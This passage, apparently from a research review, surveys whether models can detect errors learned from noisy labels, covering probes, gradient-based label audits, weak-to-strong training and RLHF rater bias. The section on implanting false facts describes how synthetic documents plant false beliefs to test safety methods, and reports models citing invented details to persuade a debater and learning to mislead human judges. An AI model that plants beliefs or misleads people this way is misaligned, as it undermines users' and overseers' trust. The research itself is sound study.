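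A probe trained on the same labels can be more accurate than the network because it is too simple to memorize them. With random errors at this rate, the most common label for each class is still the correct one, so the probe can learn it by averaging over many images. Some of the gain comes from this averaging rather than from the network. However, the probe was often more accurate on later layers than on the raw images, so the network had also learned useful features.

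Probes trained on true labels are harder to interpret. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that such a probe reached 95% accuracy on MNIST even when all the labels used to train the network were random. Those labels contained no information about the digits, so the probe must have learned to recognize the digits itself, using what the network's layers had kept of each image. A high probe score may therefore mean only that a layer preserves its input.

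*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) avoided this problem with a method that uses no labels. Liu and Lu trained small networks on addition that wraps around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. For a closely related network trained on clean answers, mathematicians know an exact solution, in which each hidden neuron's weights form waves of a single frequency. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. After training with 80% wrong answers, the unfiltered network's output was badly corrupted, but the filtered network answered new problems almost perfectly. The discarded frequencies mostly stored the memorized errors.

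This is strong evidence that the network had learned the rule and that memorization hid it. But the filter works because Liu and Lu knew what the rule should look like. Keeping the neurons that contributed most to the output requires no such knowledge, but it improved accuracy far less because the rule was spread across neurons that also stored errors.

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict within small language models. They trained a four-layer model on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers, until it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers while still solving new sums. They then applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer would produce. For the mislabeled sums, layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the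 figures were about 0% and 100%.

In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A model could recall a memorized wrong answer without identifying the mentor, but when Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the activations, recall of the wrong answers also got worse. The models were therefore using part of their correct reasoning to recall the wrong answers. These results apply when 2% to 10% of the labels are wrong. Most of the data then follow the rule, so a model benefits from learning it.

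### A gradient test for memorized errors

Finding the right answer inside a network is only half of recognizing a mistake, because something must also compare it with the wrong one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, make such a comparison for training labels. Their test needs the finished model and its labeled training data, but no clean labels:

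1. **Compute the gradient of one example.** For example i with label y, the gradient gᵢ(y) lists how strongly the loss pushes on each weight to make that label more probable. The test uses weights from the last four blocks of the network.
2. **Normalize it.** The test takes the absolute value of every entry and divides by their sum, qᵢ(y) = |gᵢ(y)| / Σ|gᵢ(y)|. The result, the gradient allocation, gives each weight's share of the total push.
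3. **Compare it with class averages.** Let μ_c be the average allocation of the other examples labeled c. The margin measures how much better the example fits its own label than the closest alternative: mᵢ(y) = cos(qᵢ(y), μ_y) − max cos(qᵢ(y), μ_c), where the maximum is over all classes c other than y. The cosine is 1 for identical patterns and lower for less similar ones.
4. **Swap the label.** The test relabels the example as the closest other class, a, and repeats steps 1 to 3. It flags the original label as wrong if mᵢ(a) is greater than mᵢ(y).

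Consider a photograph of a cat with the label "dog". Suppose its allocation has a similarity of 0.60 to the dog average and 0.70 to the cat average, so its margin is −0.10. With the label "cat", the similarities might become 0.90 to the cat average and 0.55 to the dog average, for a margin of 0.35. The swap improves the fit, so the test flags the label. (The numbers are invented.)

The pattern changes in this way because each layer's gradient combines the activations from the image with the error signal from the label. When a cat is labeled "dog", the gradient combines a cat's activations with a dog's error signal, and that combination is typical of neither class. Fitting the label shrinks the error signal almost to zero, so the gradient's size no longer reveals the mistake. Normalizing the gradient removes its size and keeps its pattern. When Li and colleagues skipped normalization, the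 test's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell from 0.965 to 0.784.

Two pretrained image networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10N, which adds labels from human annotators to the CIFAR-10 photographs. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. After the networks had fitted 99–100% of those wrong labels, the allocation still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94–0.96. The AUC fell to 0.73–0.76 for three simpler signals: the loss, the size of the gradient, and self-influence, which estimates how much a training step on an example would lower that example's own loss. The label-swap rule found 61–72% of the wrong labels, and at least 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Flagging labels that disagreed with the network's prediction found at most 1% of the wrong labels.

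The table compares the label-swap test with the loss in other settings, always after long training. The image results come from one of the two networks.

| Data and errors | AUC of label-swap test | AUC of loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 0.995 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% confusable | 0.992 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% confusable | 0.935 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% from single annotators | 0.900 | 0.830 |
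| Text, mean of nine settings | 0.723 | 0.564 |

The signal is much weaker on text, where the test flagged few of the wrong labels once the models had fitted them. It also depends on the class averages. If a rule mislabeled most images of cats as dogs, the average for the "dog" class would resemble a mislabeled cat, and the test would probably miss those wrong labels.

Li and colleagues also found that the information disappears at the end of the network. When they computed the test from only the final features and output probabilities, its AUC fell from 0.957 after two passes through the data to 0.654 at the end of training. When they used the last four blocks, the AUC was still 0.958. Memorization had changed mostly the end of the network, as in the small language models of Du and colleagues.

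These results don't mean that the network can recognize its own mistakes. An outside auditor runs the test and needs the training labels to compute the gradients. When the network classifies an image, it computes no gradients and compares nothing with class averages. For a new image, an auditor could use the network's own answer in place of the label, but the experiments cover only training examples. An auditor who has a copy of the network from early in training may not need the test, since after two passes the loss alone reached 0.98 on the noisiest human labels.

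Li and colleagues removed the examples the auditor flagged and trained again from the original starting point. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47 points. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so the gain depended on which examples they removed. Confident learning, an older method that trains four extra models to find suspicious labels, led to about the same accuracy after retraining as the auditor did.

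### Probes on language models trained to err

The question is harder for large language models, because they learn many facts before anyone fine-tunes them on wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

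The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, where the models gave wrong answers. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it closed:

share recovered = (AUROC of probe − AUROC of floor) / (AUROC of ceiling − AUROC of floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe that has learned Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. On questions harder than any in the probe's training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. Probes on middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

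The design makes the truth easier to find than it would be after uniform corruption, in which every prompt gets labels from the same faulty source. Mallen and colleagues also trained their models to answer Alice's questions correctly, so the models had to keep computing the right answer and use the name to choose which answer to give. Training only on faulty answers creates no such need. For their probes, the researchers could also use prompts on which the model was reliably truthful, but an engineer with a uniformly corrupted model has no such prompts. The experiment shows that a model can encode the truth while it outputs something else, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens after ordinary label errors.

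In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one only on correct answers and the other only on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the activations of the two copies almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999.

Zolfaghari's controls suggest that the probe may be detecting differences that any fine-tuning run leaves, rather than information about the correct labels. Probes were equally good at distinguishing two more copies trained on random subsets of data unrelated to correctness, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these two copies was mostly distinct from the one that separated the correct and incorrect copies, but removing it still made the original probe less certain. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions,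 the probe's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. The copies in the rewording test may have had different training settings, which could explain part of the drop.

Zolfaghari states that the study does not test whether the models still encode which answers are correct. Its probes were trained to distinguish one copy of a model from another, so they could succeed even if neither copy encoded anything about correctness. Testing for that knowledge requires comparing right and wrong answers within the same model.

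Even within one model, a probe may detect something other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but got almost every comparison backward in some early layers when the statements contained a "not". In middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both kinds of statement. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) notes that an internal signal of falsity may fade after fine-tuning either because the model has stopped treating the statement as false or because the readout no longer fits the changed network.

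Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, although they did not vary the training labels. They gave a 2-billion-parameter model three-digit sums and selected a set in which it got half wrong. Probes on the model's activations recovered the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A probe that only copied the model's output would be right about half the time, so the activations must have contained more information about the correct answer than the output did.

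Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe was doing the addition itself. Other probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy by layer 5, but probes for the sum succeeded only much later in the network. If the probe were doing the addition, it should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. They conclude that the probe probably refines partial, noisy information about the answer. Most of their probes detected errors with over 90% accuracy, either by comparing the correct digit with the model's own or by predicting correctness directly. In word problems that involved only addition, they used such probes to decide which steps the model should redo. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without introducing errors into correct ones.

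### Internal accuracy and stated confidence

A model can also encode how likely it is to be right without reporting that likelihood. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In one model, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

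Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so an activation could shift toward "likely to be right" with almost no shift toward "says it is confident". Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the two signals are largely unrelated.

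The result depends partly on how one defines the directions. Miao and Ungar also computed an accuracy direction by subtracting the average activations for low accuracy from those for high accuracy, and computed a confidence direction the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. Asking for an answer and a rating together may make the rating worse.

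They used the internal signal to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, the first probe estimates the model's chance of success. While the model states its confidence, the system adds a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activations, chosen to bring the stated confidence to that estimate. The model solves the problem in a separate pass, so the adjustment cannot affect its answers. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

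The correction can be no better than the probe. An engineer who only needs a reliable number could show users the probe's estimate without changing the model's activations. The estimate also applies to a question rather than a particular answer, so it cannot identify which attempts at a problem failed. The probe of Xi and colleagues was also weak at this task.

Miao and Ungar did not train any models on corrupted labels, but their method could help an engineer choose how to repair a model that was trained on them. The engineer could fit a probe on a few hundred answers with verified labels and test it on other answers, including answers to reworded questions. If the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, correcting the stated confidence may be enough. If it does no better, the probe provides no useful signal for steering, and the model probably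 needs further training on clean labels.

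## Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Li and colleagues' label-swap test would probably miss errors that follow a rule, and a model that checks its own work has a similar problem. Suppose a thousand worked algebra problems in a training set each contain a mistake. If the mistakes are random, one solution might drop a sign and another might add two numbers incorrectly. But if all thousand expand a(b + c) as ab + c, the model can learn that step as a rule. It will then reach the same wrong answer each time it reworks a problem, so rechecking won't reveal the mistake.

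### Two solutions to every problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error in small language models trained from scratch, so the models had no other knowledge to draw on. Each of the main training sets contained 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

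Krestnikov then measured how each model divided its probability between right and wrong solutions:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for the problem. There are about 12 of these on average for random errors and exactly one for a false rule. Each problem appeared once with each kind of solution, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

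| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: pairwise test | False rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The second figure is slightly below 50% because the rule's solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%, so the model assigned essentially equal probability to true and false algebra.

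The usual way to measure such a preference is the pairwise test, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one scores higher. Suppose a model gives the correct solution half of its probability and spreads the other half evenly over 12 possible errors because it can't predict which will appear. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution scores higher in every comparison, even though the model splits its probability equally between right and wrong. A false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem, so this effect doesn't raise its test results. For random errors at 86 million parameters, the pairwise test put the correct solution 37 points above chance, about four times the 9-point advantage in the full count.

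The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on these data, but their very low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with only correct solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters still gave about a third of the probability to wrong solutions it had never seen. On a second training set, in which each problem had either a right or a wrong solution, models with 12 million or more parameters showed a preference for correct solutions, and the share at 86 million was similar, at 59.4%.

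Adding more random errors did not remove the preference. With two wrong solutions for each correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 44.9% of the probability, compared with the 33.3% that frequency alone would give. With four wrong solutions, the figures were 36.1% and 20%. Frequency mattered much more when the errors followed a rule. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. (The pairwise test is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong solution.)

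One exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first product in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Although this rule was as regular as the others, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct solution, and the model with 3.5 million assigned it 62.6%. A consistent error therefore does not always become as probable as the correct solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

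The paper's title comes from an earlier theory that models favor the truth because it takes less information to describe. Krestnikov tested this with a false rule that required up to 64 separate constants, but the correct solution's share did not rise. The share did fall when the errors became predictable. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it was 54% to 57% when each problem's wrong solution was a random choice from a fixed set, and 43% to 45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the data, and lower confidence overall could explain part of the fall.

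Krestnikov didn't test whether the models could recognize their errors, but the probabilities they give to answers are some indirect evidence. A model that has seen the true rule and the false one equally often gives each answer a probability near 50%, so the user can at least see that the answer is in doubt. If every label had come from the false rule, the data would contain no competing answer, and a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the wrong answer a probability of 100%.

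### Students that know more than their teachers

Language models that developers fine-tune on faulty labels have usually learned a great deal beforehand, and some of it contradicts the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on the small model's labels. The small model is the teacher and the large one the student. The researchers wanted to know whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured the student's progress as the share of a performance gap:

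share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on true labels. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 0.

On language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. Recovery was usually only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

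The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, since their rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. For example, if a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat at least a third of the teacher's errors. Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels.

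In a smaller experiment with simple classifiers, Burns and colleagues varied the pattern of errors but kept their number the same. When the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors and was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced those errors with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

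In another experiment, every prompt included a sentence stating the teacher's label, which made imitation trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The students had the same prior knowledge as before, but they could fit the labels perfectly without it by repeating the added sentence.

Long training had a similar effect. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a simplified case with two image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but they observed that further training could make it worse. This resembles the way image classifiers learn early and memorize later, but a classifier has to see the same examples repeatedly to memorize random errors, whereas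 a student can learn the pattern in its teacher's errors from examples it sees only once.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the theory to calibration. For questions with two possible answers, their result implies:

|ECE of student − ECE of teacher| ≤ √(1 − e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, which measures how far they differ and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the teacher always gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and the student gives the same answer 0.74. Then d is about 0.01, and the two ECEs can differ by at most 0.10. Since the ECEs in question are often smaller than that, the limit is of little use unless the student copies its teacher almost exactly. The student's calibration error must then be close to the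 teacher's, whether that is large or small.

Yao and colleagues tested this with two older families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which learned to pick the less harmful of two replies. The smallest models, which served as teachers, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of only 0.042 and 0.049, and larger models tended to have higher ECEs. As the students trained longer on their teachers' labels, their accuracy and ECE fell toward those of the teachers, so imitation improved their calibration. But the largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than its teacher, the smallest GPT-2 model, which was right 91% of the time.

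A lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that a student has become better at recognizing its mistakes. A student that copies its teacher's errors and confidence can identify those errors no better than the teacher could. It might have caught some of them using its own knowledge, but its answers no longer reflect that knowledge. Long training with a badly calibrated teacher would probably harm both accuracy and calibration.

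To reduce the student's imitation of its teacher, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that reinforced the student's own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also favors students with more confident predictions. However, the added term could make the student more accurate but overconfident, as could the similar term that Liu and colleagues used for image classifiers.

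*Trust Functions* (2026) instead describes a way to filter the labels before the student trains on them. A small network, trained on examples with known answers, predicts from the teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. The filter can remove only errors that leave some trace in those activations.

### Implanting false facts

In weak-to-strong training, the student's prior knowledge helps it resist the errors in its labels. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome that resistance and implant false facts in language models. Researchers can use models with known false beliefs to test safety methods. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it treats the claim much as it treats facts from its original training.

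To implant a false fact, Slocum and colleagues started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting background and consequences. A language model proposed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then wrote the documents and revised them once. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually implanting one fact at a time.

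The 24 facts varied in how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew:

- Some concerned events after the end of the model's original training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries.
- Some changed earlier events that few documents mention, such as a golfer's decision in 2022 about joining a rival tour.
- Subtle technical falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
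- Egregious falsehoods contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The models often used the implanted facts in tasks that never mentioned them. To test whether models would use the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the researchers asked them for smart-oven software, advice on safety in commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

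They then tested whether the models could find the error themselves. In one test, they told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find what was wrong in a passage that stated the implanted fact. A third test was a four-turn debate in which another language model pointed out contradictions. Most of the false beliefs survived, although the egregious ones held up less well. Some models tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented documents.

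The tests can expose a superficial belief. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the model's instructions without fine-tuning, the model used the fact in its work but often abandoned it under the same pressure.

Longer reasoning also had a negligible effect on the model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six false facts and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. It switched sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that models may not have learned to use reasoning to question what they firmly believe, and that later training could change this.

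The probability that the original model gave to the false version of a fact was a good predictor of whether it took hold, explaining roughly 60% of the variation on most tests. Consistency among the documents also mattered much more than realism, and the credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference. Even a notice at the top of every document that its content was false weakened only the egregious beliefs. These findings fit Krestnikov's results, in which wrong examples had the most influence when they agreed with one another.

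### Evidence from inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. Except for the most egregious facts, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, so using it to check the model would have repeated the error.

A more demanding probe did better, identifying most of the false facts that researchers had implanted in a model with 8 billion parameters. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one, so it could detect a false implant only through a signal that held across topics. The probes missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

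The probe's success on the other facts doesn't prove that the model represented them as false. The invented documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts to reduce this problem, but could not rule it out.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested the same kind of implant with a tool that translates activations in the middle of a network into words. When the original model repeated a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translation. After fine-tuning on a false fact, a model no longer showed this signal for that fact, but the signal for other false claims remained largely intact.

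In the same study, models trained on documents about a single false fact also lost the ability to tell real entities from fictional or invented ones, although their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. The cause might be the falsehood or simply the training on one topic. Training models in the same way on a true fact would help distinguish the two.

Other researchers have found that implanted beliefs are less consistent than these results suggest. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* that models can recall an implanted fact when asked directly but ignore it in a practical task. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may only be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the false law of gravity to solve physics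 problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

### Detectable errors and adopted beliefs

The false law of gravity is a detectable error because it contradicts the model's other knowledge, and the right question exposes the conflict. Planetary orbits, the tides and many physics exercises all depend on the true law. Few other facts depend on a golfer's decision in 2022. Once thousands of documents repeat a false version of that decision, little else in the model contradicts it, and the error becomes an adopted belief.

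Common self-checks work poorly on false beliefs that a model has learned from wrong labels. Whether the model judges its own answer, samples it again or reasons about it for longer, it draws on the same false information, so its confidence may stay high. Finding the error requires information from outside the model, such as a verified label or a second model trained on different data.

Adopted beliefs can also make a model's general ability to recognize mistakes look worse than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's right answers have higher confidence than its ordinary mistakes in 85% of pairs, but that adopted errors get the same confidence as right answers. If a tenth of the errors are adopted, the overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.82. If half are adopted, it falls to about 0.68, even though the model's confidence in its ordinary mistakes hasn't changed.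 Researchers can distinguish these effects by scoring the questions that the false rule covers separately from the rest.

No experiment described here reports that comparison. Krestnikov measured preferences between answers, Burns and colleagues focused on accuracy, and Yao and colleagues measured calibration without separating copied errors from new ones. Slocum and colleagues came closest by testing whether models would reject specific errors, but they did not compare confidence on those errors with confidence on ordinary mistakes.

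Asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed an implanted fact, probably because the invented documents so often described the fact as surprising. Errors that a model learns from raters who share a bias, or from its own most common answer, are unlikely to come with such a clue.

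## Rater mistakes in human preference training

Human raters make random and consistent errors. A tired rater may click on the wrong answer, and many raters may prefer answers that sound confident. RLHF trains a reward model on the raters' choices, then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. Random mistakes make the scores separate good answers from bad ones less clearly. The reward model also learns any bias the raters share, and training the language model on its scores can magnify that bias.

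### Random mistakes flatten the rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It converts the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

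Suppose raters would prefer A with probability P if they made no mistakes, but random mistakes reverse a share e of their choices. The earlier formula for random label errors, applied to two classes, then gives the probability P′ that a recorded choice favors A:

P′ = (1 − 2e) · P + e

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.25, P′ is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25, or 0.70. The table shows the effect of the same error rate on three preferences.

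| Preference without mistakes | Reward gap | Preference with 25% reversed | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.745 | 1.07 |

The better answer still gets the higher reward as long as mistakes reverse fewer than half of the choices. But mistakes shrink large reward gaps much more than small ones. When they reverse 25% of choices, the gap between two answers can't exceed 1.10, so an answer that almost everyone prefers gets only a slightly higher reward than one that 90% prefer.

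Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, confirmed the flattening in a simulation where one answer was always better than the other. An ordinary reward model's preference probability for the better answer settled near 0.8 when 20% of the choices were reversed and near 0.6 when 40% were reversed.

### A shared bias grows during training

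In the second stage of RLHF, the language model trains to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result of this stage has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets training move the model far from the starting model to increase reward.

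If raters mildly prefer a confident wording of an answer to a hedged wording of the same answer, choosing it 62% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the confident wording a reward bonus of about 0.5. With β = 0.1, this bonus multiplies the odds of the confident wording by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. The multiplier is the same for right and wrong answers, because the bonus depends only on the wording.

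An invented example shows the effect on self-knowledge. Before training, a model uses confident wording for 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Using the wording to predict correctness gives an AUROC of 0.70. After training, the model uses confident wording for 99.6% of its right answers and 97.4% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.51, close to chance.

The model may still have information about which of its answers are wrong. The bonus adds the same amount to the log-odds of confident wording for right and wrong answers, so the gap between them on that scale stays the same. An engineer with access to the probabilities could still separate the two, but a user who reads a single answer doesn't see those probabilities. Villuri and colleagues did something similar by moving the threshold of a model that always answered YES.

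Random mistakes weaken the shared bias too. Reversing 25% of choices lowers the preference for confident wording from 62% to 56%, and the multiplier from 148 to about 12. But random mistakes weaken strong preferences more, so a mild bias gains relative influence. For example, if raters would choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time without random mistakes, the reward for correctness is 4.4 times the bonus for confidence before the reversals and 3.4 times after.

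Real training usually stops well short of the ideal result, so a multiplier of 148 is not a forecast. But it shows how a preference that looks harmless in the comparison data can dominate a model's wording.

### How often raters are wrong

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Not all of these are mistakes, since two raters may disagree about which of two poems is better without either being wrong. A single error rate doesn't separate such disagreements from mistakes.

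One way to look for real mistakes is to reverse the suspicious labels and see whether training improves. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the human choices in a dialogue dataset and 20% of those in a summarization dataset. Training with DPO on the reversed choices produced better models than training on the originals. The reversals therefore probably corrected more labels than they made wrong, though some may have been mistaken.

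Rater error is easier to measure when a verified answer exists. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether a model's outputs were correct. When people had three minutes to check an answer to a two-option question about a long story, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experienced student programmers, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, misjudged 31% of the outputs. The outputs in both cases came from models that had not yet been through RLHF. These figures are not estimates for preference data in general, because the tasks were hard, time was limited, and people judged single outputs instead of comparing two.

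### Raters' taste for confidence and agreement

Raters' biases matter more for a model's self-knowledge than their overall error rate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with their own views.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedging affects people's acceptance of messages from an AI partner that is sometimes wrong. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong messages and none of the correct ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong messages, compared with 59% without hedges. Their acceptance of correct messages barely changed.

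The researchers also had the AI hedge where it was uncertain. Of the 42 messages it hedged, 29 were wrong. Hedging reduced acceptance by about 16 points for wrong messages and about 18 points for correct ones, although neither drop was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, imprecise hedging lowers acceptance of right answers about as much as wrong ones. The participants were users with a task to finish, not raters producing training data, but raters who reacted the same way would teach a model that expressing doubt lowers its ratings.

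The reason people favor agreeable answers is less certain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests egocentric bias, the tendency to overvalue one's own views, but does not measure it.

Reward models can also add biases that the raters did not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges. The models favored agreeable answers about as often as people did, which is consistent with a bias inherited from raters. But their preferences for jargon and vague statements differed widely from the human judges' preferences, so better raters would not necessarily remove those biases.

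### Reward models that favor high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether reward models give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence. They appended a random confidence score to each answer in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score when they compared two copies of the same answer. This happened with both better and worse answers. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without scores. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, showed the same bias.

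The problem has lasted. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. They reasoned that a reward model able to do a task should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

direct and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

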